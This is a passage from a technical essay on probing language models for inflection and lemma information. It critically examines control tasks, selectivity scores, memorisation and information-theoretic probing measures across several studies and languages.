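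The highest selectivity for each language ranged from 34 points in Afrikaans to 69 in Korean. Selectivity tended to rise with depth and to be lower where the probe had more training data. Spanish and Afrikaans, which had the lowest selectivity, each had over 20,000 words in their 800 sentences, while the other five languages each had fewer than 18,000. Afrikaans also has the least inflection of the seven, so Shapiro and colleagues could not tell whether its low selectivity was due to the language or the amount of data.

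They then trained probes on six of the languages together. These scored slightly lower than the single-language probes but had higher selectivity. If higher selectivity means less memorisation, the combined probes should also lose less accuracy on words not in their training data. This was generally true in four of the six languages (Croatian, Finnish, Hebrew and Turkish), and some of the Hebrew and Turkish probes did better on new words than on familiar ones. In Afrikaans there was little difference between the two kinds of probe, and in Spanish the combined probes generally lost more.

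A probe trained only on Croatian also scored 0.70 on Slovenian. Memorising Croatian words would help only with forms that the two languages share. They share several auxiliary verbs, which accounts for some of the success, but Shapiro and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain all of it.

### Rare inflections and rare words

High overall accuracy can hide poor results on rare inflections. Li and Subramani found that probes did better on forms more common in the training data, and that this effect was stronger for lemmas than for inflections. Averaged over BERT Base's layers, the linear probe correctly classified 97% of singular nouns but only 82% of comparatives and 76% of superlatives. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, it correctly classified about 65% of comparatives and 63% of superlatives. These two categories together make up just over 1% of the English data, so the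 errors barely affect overall accuracy.

The training set contains only about 200 superlatives. With so few examples, a probe can fail to learn a general rule, even though many English superlatives end in *-est*, just as it can fail to memorise the words. The multi-layer probe did better than the linear probe, with 94% on BERT Base's superlatives, so the vectors contained information that the linear probe had missed.

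The frequency of a category does not fully explain a probe's accuracy on it. Plural nouns are much rarer than singular ones, yet BERT Base's linear probe is slightly more accurate on them. Third-person verbs, with only 249 test examples, reach 96%. The lemma results by part of speech are even weaker evidence for an effect of frequency. Li and Subramani point to low accuracy on pronouns and prepositions, but the counts list just one of each. Adverbs, with a count of 23, score higher than nouns, with 1,739. A lemma probe's accuracy presumably depends on how often each word occurs, which the size of the word's grammatical category does not show.

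### Changes during pretraining

Li and Subramani probed copies of Pythia and OLMo 2 saved during training to see when the difference between lemmas and inflection appears. Inflection accuracy was high and stable across the copies they tested, while lemma accuracy peaked early and then slowly declined.

In an earlier version of their paper, Li and Subramani stressed that the pattern emerges early and remains stable, and suggested that it comes more from the structure of these models than from long training. In the published abstract, they say that inflection stabilises early while the representation of lexical identity continues to change. The later wording fits the decline in lemma accuracy better.

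Wang and colleagues tracked selectivity through training in two smaller Pythia models. For properties such as part of speech, the control scores changed very little, so selectivity mostly followed the score on the real task. Across the layers of a finished model, at least for inflection, the real scores stay nearly constant while the control scores vary, so selectivity mostly depends on the control scores.

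Stable control scores also suggest that word identity stays about equally easy to recover throughout training. This is hard to reconcile with the slow decline in lemma accuracy that Li and Subramani found, but the models and tasks were different, so both results could be right.

### From memorisation to more cautious explanations

Li and Subramani concluded in the first version of their paper that models encode inflection through generalisable abstractions but word identity mainly by memorisation. In another preprint version they went further, taking high selectivity as a sign that models learn general rules of inflection, and near-zero selectivity as a sign that retrieving a lemma "relies entirely on memorization". These claims are about the language models, but the evidence for them was how well probes performed.

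In the published abstract, Li and Subramani suggest that models keep inflectional information across layers while "trading off lexical identity for compact, predictive representations". They call representations compact when a few directions account for most of the variation among a layer's vectors. The abstract does not mention memorisation.

Their own measurements only partly support this idea. In Pythia 6.9B, 90% of the variation is spread over 1,952 directions at the first layer, one in the middle and 1,925 at the last. If compactness caused the loss of lemma information, lemma accuracy should be lowest in the middle, but the multi-layer probe reaches 82% there and 66% at the last layer. The probe also predicts inflection with 97% accuracy halfway through, so other information can remain recoverable when one direction accounts for most of the variation. The "predictive" part of the suggestion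 is more plausible for models like Pythia, which have to produce the next word and may need the current word's identity less by the last layer.

The published paper also gives the number of classes and the frequency of words as possible reasons for the low selectivity of lemmas. The second preprint version had raised both in a footnote, which called the result "perhaps unsurprising" because the task has thousands of labels, many of them rare. In English, there are about 6,900 word tokens per inflection label and only seven per lemma. A probe could therefore learn inflection much more easily even if the language model handled both properties in the same way.

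## Does near-zero selectivity for lemmas show that models memorise words?

In a preprint version of their paper, Li and Subramani conclude that models "store lexical relationships through memorization". The argument goes from the probe's scores to the language model in three steps:

1. A probe predicts real lemmas about as accurately as it predicts random labels.
2. A probe can learn random labels only by memorising them, so it must be memorising the lemmas too.
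3. If the probe has to memorise lemmas, the language model must store words as separate items.

The first step is roughly right as a measurement, although the gap reaches about 20 points in some deeper layers. But the two scores are close largely because the two tasks are nearly the same. The second step is true only in a sense that applies to any language model, and the third does not follow from the second.

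### Two versions of nearly the same task

A word's form almost always determines its lemma. The lemma of *walked* is always *walk*, but the lemma of *saw* is *see* in "she saw him" and *saw* in "a rusty saw". The form always determines the control label, because Li and Subramani assigned a random lemma to each unique word form. A probe that can identify the form and memorise one label for it will therefore do well on both the lemma task and the control task.

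The form largely determines the inflection as well as the lemma, so this alone does not explain why inflection has much higher selectivity. The two tasks differ in how many forms share a label. The English data contain 11,720 forms and eight inflections, or nearly 1,500 forms per inflection, so a probe could learn a pattern common to many forms. With 7,848 lemmas, there are only about one and a half forms per lemma.

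For the linear probe, the overlap between the two tasks follows from the ridge regression formula. Let F be a table with a row for each training token and a column for each word form, with a 1 marking the token's form. If every form has one lemma, the real labels are FM, where M is a table showing which lemma each form belongs to. The control labels are FR, where R shows which random label each form drew. Putting these into the formula gives:

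W(real) = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀFM = W(form) M

W(control) = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀFR = W(form) R

W(form), which is the same in both lines, holds the weights of a probe trained to predict the exact word form. The lemma probe's score for *walk* is the sum of the form probe's scores for *walk*, *walks*, *walked* and *walking*. The control probe differs only in how it groups the forms, so its score for a label is the sum of the form probe's scores for the unrelated forms that were randomly assigned that label.

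If each lemma has only one form, M just renames the forms. If the control task also gives every form its own label, R does the same. The two accuracies are then equal for any language model and any set of vectors.

A real control task differs slightly because two forms can receive the same label. If all labels were equally likely and there were as many forms as lemmas, more than a third of the labels would go unused and others would cover several unrelated words. Li and Subramani do not specify whether they drew lemmas with equal probability or in proportion to their frequency. Drawing by frequency would assign the common lemmas to many more unrelated forms.

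### Two toy vocabularies

A vocabulary might consist of 100 nouns with one form each, such as *furniture*, *luggage* and *advice*. The label for *luggage* would be "luggage" in the real task and might be "advice" in the control task. In both tasks, the probe has to learn 100 unrelated pairings.

A second vocabulary has 100 verbs with four forms each. In the real task, *walk*, *walks*, *walked* and *walking* all have the label "walk". In the control task they might have the labels "jump", "sing", "open" and "carry".

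Now suppose that each test has 100 tokens. Ninety are forms that occurred in the probe's training data and ten are not, although for the verbs the training data include other forms of the same lemmas. Leaving out lucky guesses, the probe would get these numbers right:

| Vocabulary and probe | Real lemmas | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, every familiar form identified | 90 | 90 | 0 |
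| Nouns, 20 familiar tokens mistaken for other words | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Verbs, every familiar form identified, no use of shared parts | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Verbs, every familiar form identified, shared parts used | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Verbs, 20 familiar tokens mistaken, shared parts used | 90 | 70 | 20 |

The nouns always give zero selectivity. A new noun form is also a new lemma, so the probe cannot label it in either task, and mistaking one noun for another counts as an error in both.

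A gap can arise in two ways with the verbs. If the vectors of *walk*, *walked* and *walking* share a part, the probe can assign *walking* to the right lemma without training on it. This adds ten points to the real task and nothing to the control task. The last row also assumes that half of the 20 mistakes are between forms of the same verb, such as *walks* for *walked*. These ten mistakes still give the right lemma in the real task but give the wrong answer in the control task.

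The size of the gap therefore depends on the vocabulary and the test set as well as the vectors. If every test token were a familiar form, a probe that could identify them all would score 100 on both tasks, even if the forms of each verb shared a large part of their vectors.

### Forms per lemma in six languages

If this is right, lemma selectivity should be zero in a language with one form per lemma and could be higher in languages with more. Li and Subramani do not make this comparison, but their published tables contain the numbers needed for it. Each ratio below is the number of distinct forms in a dataset divided by the number of lemmas. The selectivity figures, in percentage points, are for lemma probes halfway through Qwen2.5 7B, one of the models tested in all six languages.

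| Language | Forms | Lemmas | Forms per lemma | Linear probe | Multi-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 11,237 | 11,184 | 1.00 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| German | 31,890 | 24,140 | 1.32 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| English | 11,720 | 7,848 | 1.49 | 12.1 | 7.0 |
| French | 24,485 | 13,804 | 1.77 | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| Russian | 59,830 | 20,943 | 2.86 | 21.8 | 17.5 |
| Turkish | 11,680 | 3,776 | 3.09 | 0.3 | 12.8 |

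For the linear probe, the first five languages are in the expected order. The order is the same at every other reported depth above the input, and halfway through the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B. The multi-layer probe follows this order less closely, with German, English and French almost level.

The Chinese results are the best evidence that the task itself produces the low selectivity. From the input to three-quarters of the way through the model, the linear probe's lemma accuracy varies between 83% and 98%, but its selectivity stays within 0.1 points of zero. Whatever makes the lemmas harder to recover in some layers makes the random labels harder to recover by the same amount. Selectivity in Chinese would be near zero whether or not the model memorised words, so it can't be used to tell which is true.

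The comparison across languages is weaker evidence, because the datasets differ in other ways. The six languages rank in almost the same order by corpus size as by linear selectivity, and corpus size fits Turkish better than forms per lemma does. However, Shapiro and colleagues found the opposite trend in their inflection study, where selectivity tended to be lower with more training data. Another possible cause is the number of tokens per lemma, which rises from about seven in English to eight in French and nine in Russian.

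Tokenisation may matter too, because a tokeniser may split words more often in a heavily inflected language. Li and Subramani report how often words are split for English only. With only six languages that differ in so many ways, their order in the table cannot show that the number of forms per lemma caused it.

### The Turkish exception

Turkish has the most forms per lemma but almost no selectivity with the linear probe. This may be because the two probes were mixed up. According to the preprint's text, linear lemma accuracy in Turkish falls from 95% to 25%, and Turkish gains the most from a multi-layer probe. In the results tables, however, the linear probe is far more accurate than the multi-layer probe, and only the multi-layer probe falls to around 25%.

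A separate breakdown by part of speech supports the tables. For Turkish nouns in the Goldfish model, the linear probe scores 93% and the multi-layer probe 39%. The linear selectivity is therefore probably 0.3 points, as shown above. Even if the two probes' labels were swapped, Turkish would have a linear selectivity of 12.8 points, still well below Russian.

A more likely explanation is that the lemma probes did not use the full Turkish dataset, which has 20,881 tokens and 11,680 forms, or fewer than two tokens per form. If 70% of the tokens go into the training set at random, at most about 62% of test tokens can be expected to have a form that also occurs there, and only if every form occurs once or twice. With thousands of lemmas to choose from, the probe would rarely guess right on the other tokens, so its control accuracy could not be much above 62%. But at the input of the Turkish Goldfish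 model, the linear probe's control accuracy is 98%.

Nearly all the test tokens must therefore have been forms from the training set, which would be possible if the probes used only words that occur several times. The test counts for inflection also suggest that some data are missing, because the Turkish counts add up to 1,439 tokens, whereas 20% of the dataset would be nearly 4,200.

If only the frequent Turkish forms remained, many lemmas might have been left with a single form. Near-zero selectivity would then be expected from the task itself, as it is in Chinese. The published numbers do not show whether this happened, and the ratios for the other languages may also differ from those in the data the probes used.

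The English control scores suggest a similar problem. A multi-layer probe at the input of Pythia 6.9B gets 98.1% of random labels right, so nearly all of its test tokens must also have been forms it had seen in training. The test therefore gives little evidence of whether the probe can recognise a new form of a known lemma. A fairer test would keep some of each lemma's forms out of the training data.

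### What the probe has to memorise

A probe can learn to predict only the labels that occur in its training data, so if no form of *glimpse* occurs there, it cannot learn to predict "glimpse". In the linear probe, that label's column in Y contains only zeros, so all of its weights are zero and its score is zero for every vector. The multi-layer probe also has no examples of the label to learn from.

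Inflection is different because a new word usually has an inflection label that was in the probe's training data, so the probe can learn a rule that covers the word. No comparable rule could let a probe predict a lemma missing from its training data. Li and Subramani make a related point when they contrast systematic rules, such as adding *-ed*, with the item-specific nature of lexical identity. This contrast is a reasonable description of the two tasks, but it doesn't depend on any result from probing models.

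Even if the vectors encoded lemmas perfectly, the probe would still need to memorise. Suppose the vectors for all four forms of *walk* shared a part found in no other word's vector. The probe would still need labelled examples to learn that this part goes with the label "walk". Similarly, a person can see that two photographs show the same stranger without knowing the stranger's name.

"The probe memorises lemmas" can therefore mean two things. The probe may learn a separate label for every form, which would require 400 pairings in the toy verb vocabulary. Or it may learn one label for each lemma, which would require only 100, and recognise the forms by what they have in common. In the second case the probe uses a real regularity in the vectors, although it still memorises the lemma labels.

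Positive selectivity can indicate the second method, but near-zero selectivity does not rule it out, because a probe tested almost entirely on familiar and easily identified forms can get nearly everything right by either method.

### From the probe to the model

Even if the probe had learned a separate label for every form, this would not show that the language model stores every form. The model never encountered the control task's random labels, so when a probe gets 98% of them right, the mapping from words to labels is stored entirely in the probe's weights. An equally high score on real lemmas is therefore no evidence that the model stores a mapping from forms to lemmas.

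The vectors do need to identify the word, but so did the vectors of Zhang and Bowman's untrained network, which had stored no words. A lemma probe trained on such a network would probably do well on both real and random labels, so its selectivity would be low.

A trained model can have near-zero selectivity whether or not it has memorised word forms. One model could store a separate entry for every form, including *walk* and *walked*, while another could build *walked* by rule from a stem and an ending. If both produce a distinct vector for each form, a probe can learn real and random labels equally well from either model, so selectivity is near zero for both.

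A model that simply stored lemmas could even have high selectivity. Suppose it replaced every form of a verb with a single stored vector, so that *walk*, *walks*, *walked* and *walking* became identical. A probe could then identify every lemma. But if the four forms were equally common and had four different random labels, the probe could get only one of them right. Accuracy would be 100% on the lemma task and 25% on the control task, giving a selectivity of 75 points. This would usually be read as a sign of generalisation, although the model would be looking up each verb in a stored list.

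Suppose the same model adds a second part to each vector to mark the inflection. The stored lemmas haven't changed, but the four forms are distinct again. A probe that can use both parts together can learn their random labels, so control accuracy rises and lemma selectivity falls.

A lemma and an inflection together usually identify a word form. For example, the past tense of *walk* can only be *walked*. If a layer's vectors contain both, they contain nearly everything a probe needs to learn the control labels. Li and Subramani found that inflection is easy to predict at every layer, so low lemma selectivity is unsurprising in layers where the lemma is also easy to predict. The probe may still fail to learn the right combination of lemma and inflection for thousands of forms, which could explain why some gap remains between lemma and control accuracy.

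### What the low score does support

Near-zero selectivity is a good reason to interpret a high lemma score cautiously. At the input of Pythia 6.9B, the multi-layer probe has high lemma accuracy but does slightly better on random labels, so it could have predicted the lemmas by identifying each form separately. Its lemma accuracy at that layer is therefore no evidence that the vectors group *walk* with *walked*.

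When both scores are high, the result also shows that different forms of a lemma have different vectors. A probe could not give *walk* and *walked* different random labels if their vectors were the same. This counts against the hypothetical model that uses one vector for every form of a lemma, at least at the layer tested. When both scores are low, as in some of the last layers, near-zero selectivity shows only that the probe performs about equally poorly on the two tasks.

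The positive scores in deeper layers are better evidence than the near-zero ones about whether models group forms of the same lemma. Halfway through Qwen2.5 7B, the linear probe gets 83% of real lemmas and 62% of random labels right in Russian. The random labels also depend on the word's form, so the difference suggests that forms of the same lemma share something that helps the probe. It might be a representation of the lemma, but it could also be part of their spelling or a tendency to occur in similar sentences.

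## What moves a selectivity score besides the learning of a rule?

Selectivity is one accuracy minus another, so any change in it has two parts:

change in selectivity = change in real accuracy − change in control accuracy

If a probe learns a better rule for the real labels, its accuracy on them goes up and selectivity rises. But selectivity also rises when the random labels become harder to learn, even if the probe's predictions for the real labels don't change.

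### Inflection in Llama 3.1 8B

Among Li and Subramani's English models, Llama 3.1 8B has the largest rise in inflection selectivity over the first quarter of the layers. With the linear probe, the scores are as follows (accuracy in percent, selectivity in points):

| | Input | 25% depth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real inflections | 91.2 | 97.1 | +5.9 |
| Random labels | 87.1 | 45.5 | −41.6 |
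| Selectivity | 4.1 | 51.6 | +47.5 |

The fall in control accuracy accounts for 41.6 points of the 47.5-point rise in selectivity, or 88%. A probe could already predict 91% of inflections at the input. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that a representation encodes the property, but on that reading Llama would hardly encode inflection at the input and would encode it strongly eight layers later.

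Control accuracy probably falls in later layers because word identity becomes harder to read from the vectors. At the input, an unsplit word has the same vector every time it occurs, so a probe that has learned the word's random label will predict it each time. Eight layers later, the vector for *walked* differs from sentence to sentence, and the probe has to find what those vectors have in common.

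Even the 5.9 points of real accuracy may not come from a better rule, because the later layers add the context that distinguishes the noun *walk* from the verb.

### The two layers of ELMo

Several early studies found that probes predicted parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks. They also included a baseline that replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones:

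| Vectors | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | One hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| First layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Second layer | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

From the first layer to the second, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real task and 6.0 on the control task, so its selectivity rises by 5.4. This fits Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy on the real task comes from word identity, which is easier for a probe to extract closer to the input.

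The second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained baseline at predicting parts of speech, but its selectivity is 10.8 points higher. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe on the second layer cannot rely on word identity as heavily as a probe on the baseline, and must be using properties that emerged in training.

A probe that had only memorised a list should do about equally well on real and random labels, so a score of 96.6% on real labels against 65.2% on random ones suggests that the probe uses patterns shared between words. But the baseline has a similar gap, at 96.3% against 75.7%. It kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which a small network builds from each word's letters, and randomised only the layers above them. Shared patterns such as the *-ed* of past forms could therefore already be present before the first layer.

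*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) draws a narrower conclusion from the same comparison. With the one-hidden-layer probe, ELMo's second layer does no better than vectors for word types alone. The paper argues that a difference seen only with the linear probe shows that the information is perhaps more accessible in ELMo's layers, not that the word vectors lack it. It also questions why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since learning words is part of knowing a language.

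### Vector width and vocabulary size

A linear probe has one weight per label for each number in the vector, so it can memorise more when the vectors are wider. It could fit any assignment of labels to words if each word type had one fixed vector, no vector were a weighted sum of others, and there were no more types than numbers in a vector. The English data have 11,720 forms, about 15 times the width of BERT Base's vectors but only about three times the width of Llama's.

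Control accuracy at the input mostly rises with the width of the model's vectors. It is 58.6% for BERT Base (768 numbers), 64.6% for BERT Large (1,024), 80.5% for Gemma 2 2B (2,304) and 92.5% for Pythia 6.9B (4,096). Accuracy on real inflections is about 94% in all four, so the wider models look much less selective even though they represent inflection no worse. Width is not the only influence, because OLMo 2 7B also uses 4,096 numbers but has a control accuracy of 76.9%.

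The size of the vocabulary has the opposite effect. The Goldfish models share a design, and their linear probes score as follows at the input:

| Language | Word forms | Real inflections | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 11,237 | 91.1 | 68.8 | 22.3 |
| Turkish | 11,680 | 90.7 | 56.2 | 34.5 |
| English | 11,720 | 93.4 | 59.3 | 34.1 |
| French | 24,485 | 92.4 | 52.1 | 40.3 |
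| German | 31,890 | 91.1 | 49.3 | 41.8 |
| Russian | 59,830 | 93.2 | 42.7 | 50.5 |

Across the languages, accuracy on real inflections varies by less than three points, while selectivity varies by more than a factor of two. The high selectivity of Russian and German may come from their rich inflection itself, or from the larger number of word forms that rich inflection produces, which means more random labels to memorise. We cannot tell which from this comparison, especially as the languages also differ in their inflection labels.

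### The number and balance of labels

The number of labels limits how high selectivity can be. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict from the names of two countries whether they share a border. With two possible answers, the control probes scored between 49% and 52%. The real probes were 81 to 87% accurate, giving a selectivity of 30 to 37 points. Even a perfect probe would have had a selectivity of only about 50 points, so these scores are not comparable with those from an eight-label inflection task.

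The balance of the labels also affects selectivity, because evenly drawn control labels are harder to guess than real labels dominated by one category. Li and Subramani do not describe the distribution of their control labels, but in DeBERTa's last layer the multi-layer probe gets 29% of them right. If the control labels had the same balance as the real ones, guessing alone should get about 36% right.

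How the researcher draws the random labels could change selectivity a lot. A probe that had memorised the labels of 20% of the test tokens and guessed the rest would score about 49% with matched labels and 30% with even ones, so its selectivity would differ by about 19 points.

Having few labels can also make memorisation harder for a linear probe. A quarter of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, the control probe gets 45.5% of random labels right in the inflection task, which has eight labels, but 66.2% in the lemma task, which has thousands. The probe has to add up its scores for all the unrelated forms that share a label, and small errors in those scores accumulate over far more forms in the inflection task. The comparison is rough because the lemma probes seem to have used a smaller set of more frequent words. Still, it suggests that the fall of 41.6 points in Llama's control accuracy overstates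 how much word identity the vectors have lost.

### The amount of training data

Cutting the training data made Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes more selective, but with very little data, accuracy on the real task falls too. When Wang and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on three layers of Pythia 410M, median accuracy fell from 82% with the full training set to 80% with a quarter of it, 77% with a sixteenth and 72% with a sixty-fourth. Whether selectivity rises or falls depends on whether accuracy drops more on the real task or on the control task.

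Subtracting a control can remove the effect of training-set size if that effect is the same for both probes. Wang and colleagues mainly study how sensitive the model's own training loss is to the directions in its vectors that a probe uses. For the real probe alone, the peak sensitivity roughly tripled when they cut the probe's training data to a sixty-fourth. After they subtracted the value for a control probe, the median peak stayed within 14% of its full-data value at every size they tried. Training-set size can still change selectivity despite the subtraction, because a lack of data can affect learning a rule and memorising a list very differently.

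### A probe made from a prompt

The probe can also change the score. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tried to do without a separate classifier. They gave GPT-2 Small a sentence followed by the word to classify, and the model had to predict a special symbol for the word's part of speech. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, placed before the text to steer the model towards the task.

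They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

| GPT-2 | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Trained | Multi-layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Trained | Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Random | Prompt | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Random | Multi-layer | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
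| Random | Linear | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

On the trained model, the prompt reached 74.48% on the control task, which makes it the least selective of the three probes. But on the random model, it barely beat always answering with the most common tag, which gets 12.6%, so it seems to learn much less by itself than the other two.

Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by questioning the assumption that, because a model cannot contain random labels, control accuracy measures only what the probe can learn. They found that control accuracy also depends on which vectors the probe receives. When they randomised the model, control accuracy fell with all three methods, and with the prompt it fell from 74.48% to 7.66%.

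They are right that control accuracy depends on more than the probe. The trained model makes words easy to identify, and the prefix or probe learns which label goes with each word, so control accuracy does not show that GPT-2 contained the random labels. The prompt's collapse on the random model may also have a separate cause. The prefix works by influencing the model's processing, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random network prevents the prefix from learning the task.

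The result also seems to conflict with the ELMo comparison, in which untrained layers made random labels easier to learn, but the two studies used different baselines. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors under their untrained layers, while Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's parameters. Selectivity can therefore rise or fall in an "untrained" model, depending on which parts the researcher randomises.

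### Labels that depend on context

Selectivity can be negative when the real label depends on the rest of the sentence. In two of Wang and colleagues' syntactic tasks, selectivity was negative throughout training but rose steadily because the probes were getting better at the real tasks.

A probe can be accurate and still have negative selectivity. On the untrained baseline for ELMo, Hewitt and Liang's one-hidden-layer probe was 86.5% accurate at identifying the word that another word depends on, but its selectivity was −9.0. Which trained layer has the higher selectivity on this task also depends on the probe. The one-hidden-layer probe has a selectivity of −1.0 on the first layer and 1.4 on the second, whereas the simpler bilinear probe has 6.7 on the first and 6.2 on the second. Hewitt and Liang write that the second layer is more selective with every probe, but their bilinear scores are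 a small exception.

Inflection depends much less on context. The best English probes get 94.4% of real inflections right even at the input, where they have no context. The few points they miss put the real task at a small disadvantage, which shrinks as the layers add context. Part of the rise in inflection selectivity therefore comes from telling the noun *walk* from the verb *walk*, rather than from learning how English forms its past tense.

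### Selectivity during pretraining

Wang and colleagues' main question was whether the training loss becomes sensitive to a property before probes get better at predicting it. Control scores barely changed during pretraining, so using the real scores instead of selectivity changed the order of these two events for only one of the 12 tasks in each model.

In Li and Subramani's lemma results, by contrast, accuracy falls over pretraining in Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B while selectivity rises, which is possible only if control accuracy falls faster. They take the rise to mean that the model gets better at separating linguistic features from the control task. It could equally mean that *walk* and *walked* become harder to tell apart, since confusing them makes the control probe answer wrongly but doesn't change the lemma probe's answer.

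A selectivity curve can rise because the real score rose, as in Wang and colleagues' study, or because the control score fell. Researchers need to report both scores to show which happened.

### When selectivity exceeds the probe's own score

On the five tasks in which Wang and colleagues' probes predicted numbers for unseen words or word sequences, selectivity was higher than the real probe's own score. The cause was the control probe's negative R², which follows from how R² is calculated:

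R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared distances from the average)

The control probe cannot predict the random numbers assigned to unseen sequences, so predicting anything other than the average tends to increase its errors and push its R² below zero.

Selectivity subtracts the control probe's score from the real probe's. The more closely the control probe fits the noise in its training data, the worse it does on new sequences, so selectivity can rise even if the real probe has not improved. On the hardest of the five tasks, the real probe reached an R² of only 0.18 in Pythia 1B, but selectivity was higher than that because the control probe's R² was negative.

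### Dividing errors instead of subtracting accuracies

Liétard and colleagues used a different score for tasks that predict numbers. They trained probes to predict a place's coordinates or population from its name, and compared each probe's error with the average error of ten control probes trained on shuffled answers:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task ÷ error on the control task)

A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that matches the control scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the control has a negative score. For the coordinates of cities, a multi-layer probe on BERT Large scored 0.585, so its average error in kilometres was 58.5% smaller than the control's. A linear probe that predicted countries' populations from Word2Vec, an older set of fixed word vectors, scored −0.242.

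The same formula works for classification if error means the share of wrong answers, and it changes the ELMo comparison. With the linear probe, the first layer has an error rate of 2.8% on the real task and 28.8% on the control task, a reduction of 90.3%. The second layer's error rates are 3.4% and 34.8%, a reduction of 90.2%, so its 5.4-point advantage in selectivity disappears on this measure. With the one-hidden-layer probe, the second layer still has the larger reduction, 74.6% compared with 62.5%.

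Error reduction is useful when a difference in raw errors would be hard to interpret, but it still depends on the control. With the linear probe, GPT-2 had the largest real error of any model in the country population task but also the highest error reduction, because its control error was unusually large. The score also becomes unstable when the control probe makes very few errors. At the input of Pythia 6.9B, the multi-layer probe gets 97.6% of lemmas and 98.1% of random labels right, so selectivity is only −0.5 points but error reduction is about −26%.

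### Controls for other shortcuts

A probe might use shortcuts other than word identity. The two controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* target one of them, a state's position in a chain of reasoning. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position.

The study scores its probes by the chance that they rank a random successful state above a random failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes of Llama 3.1 8B average 0.836 over 25 tasks. A control that assigns one random label to each position scores 0.615, so the probe can detect position to some extent. A control that shuffles the real labels within each position scores 0.552. Selectivity is therefore 0.221 with the first control and 0.284 with the second.

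The random-label control measures how well a probe can use a shortcut when it has nothing else to go on. Shuffling within positions measures how much the shortcut helps with the real labels, which is closer to what a researcher usually wants to know. On one task, judging causes with Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored only 0.524, below the random-label control and barely above the shuffling control.

A researcher can also test a shortcut directly on the real labels. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They compared it with a list that used only the last word before the verb. Always giving the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time, the list was right 84.7% of the time, and the probe reached about 93%, so the probe beat the shortcut by about eight points.

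For inflection, a list of each form's most common label would also be hard to beat on familiar words. Probes at the input get up to 94.4% right without any context, and the list should do at least about as well. A more informative control might give a random label to each final piece that the tokenizer produces, so that every word ending in the piece "ed" would share a label. This would test whether a probe is reading the last piece of a split word, which the usual control task cannot detect because it gives those words unrelated labels.

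## Do information and description-length measures do better?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to penalising probes for memorisation, because learning words is part of knowing a language. Choosing the most selective probe favours one that is bad at memorising, which might recognise *walked* as a past form but fail on *sang*. The paper recommends using the most accurate probe available, however complex.

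### Probing as mutual information

This advice follows from a definition of what a probe measures. The entropy of a label, H(T), is the uncertainty about it in bits, which is 3 for eight equally likely inflections. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the vector R. The difference is the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The true probabilities behind H(T | R) are unknown, but a probe's expected loss gives an upper bound on it. The loss on each token is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the vectors encoding the property.

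The paper applies the same reasoning to Hewitt and Liang's flexible probe, which misclassified names such as "Dataproducts" as plurals. Flexible probes were at least as accurate overall as the more selective ones, so the paper argues that flexible probes misrepresent the vectors less often on the whole.

The definition has an awkward consequence. According to the data-processing inequality, no function f of a sentence S can contain more information about a label than the sentence itself:

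I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A language model is such a function. If it never gives two tokens exactly the same vector, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the model loses no information. BERT's vectors then hold exactly as much information about inflection as the plain text. The paper accepts this, and calls the search for syntax in such vectors "nonsensical" under its own definition because we know the answer in advance.

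Mutual information also cannot distinguish labels that follow a rule from labels that have to be memorised word by word. In a control task, each word type has a fixed random label, and the vector identifies the type. With eight equally likely labels, the vectors therefore share 3 bits of information with the random labels. This is the maximum for eight labels, so eight real inflections could not share more information with the vectors.

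The paper compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, by probing both for parts of speech in eleven languages. In English, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. Only five languages showed a positive gain, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. In theory the gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vectors identify the word, and the word alone determines its fastText vector. The paper attributes the negative results to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. A probe evidently finds the same information more easily in some vectors than in others, and the definition does not account for this difference.

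### Two causes of a low loss

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score shows that the vectors encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend this distinction with the same mathematics. A probe's expected loss breaks down as follows:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

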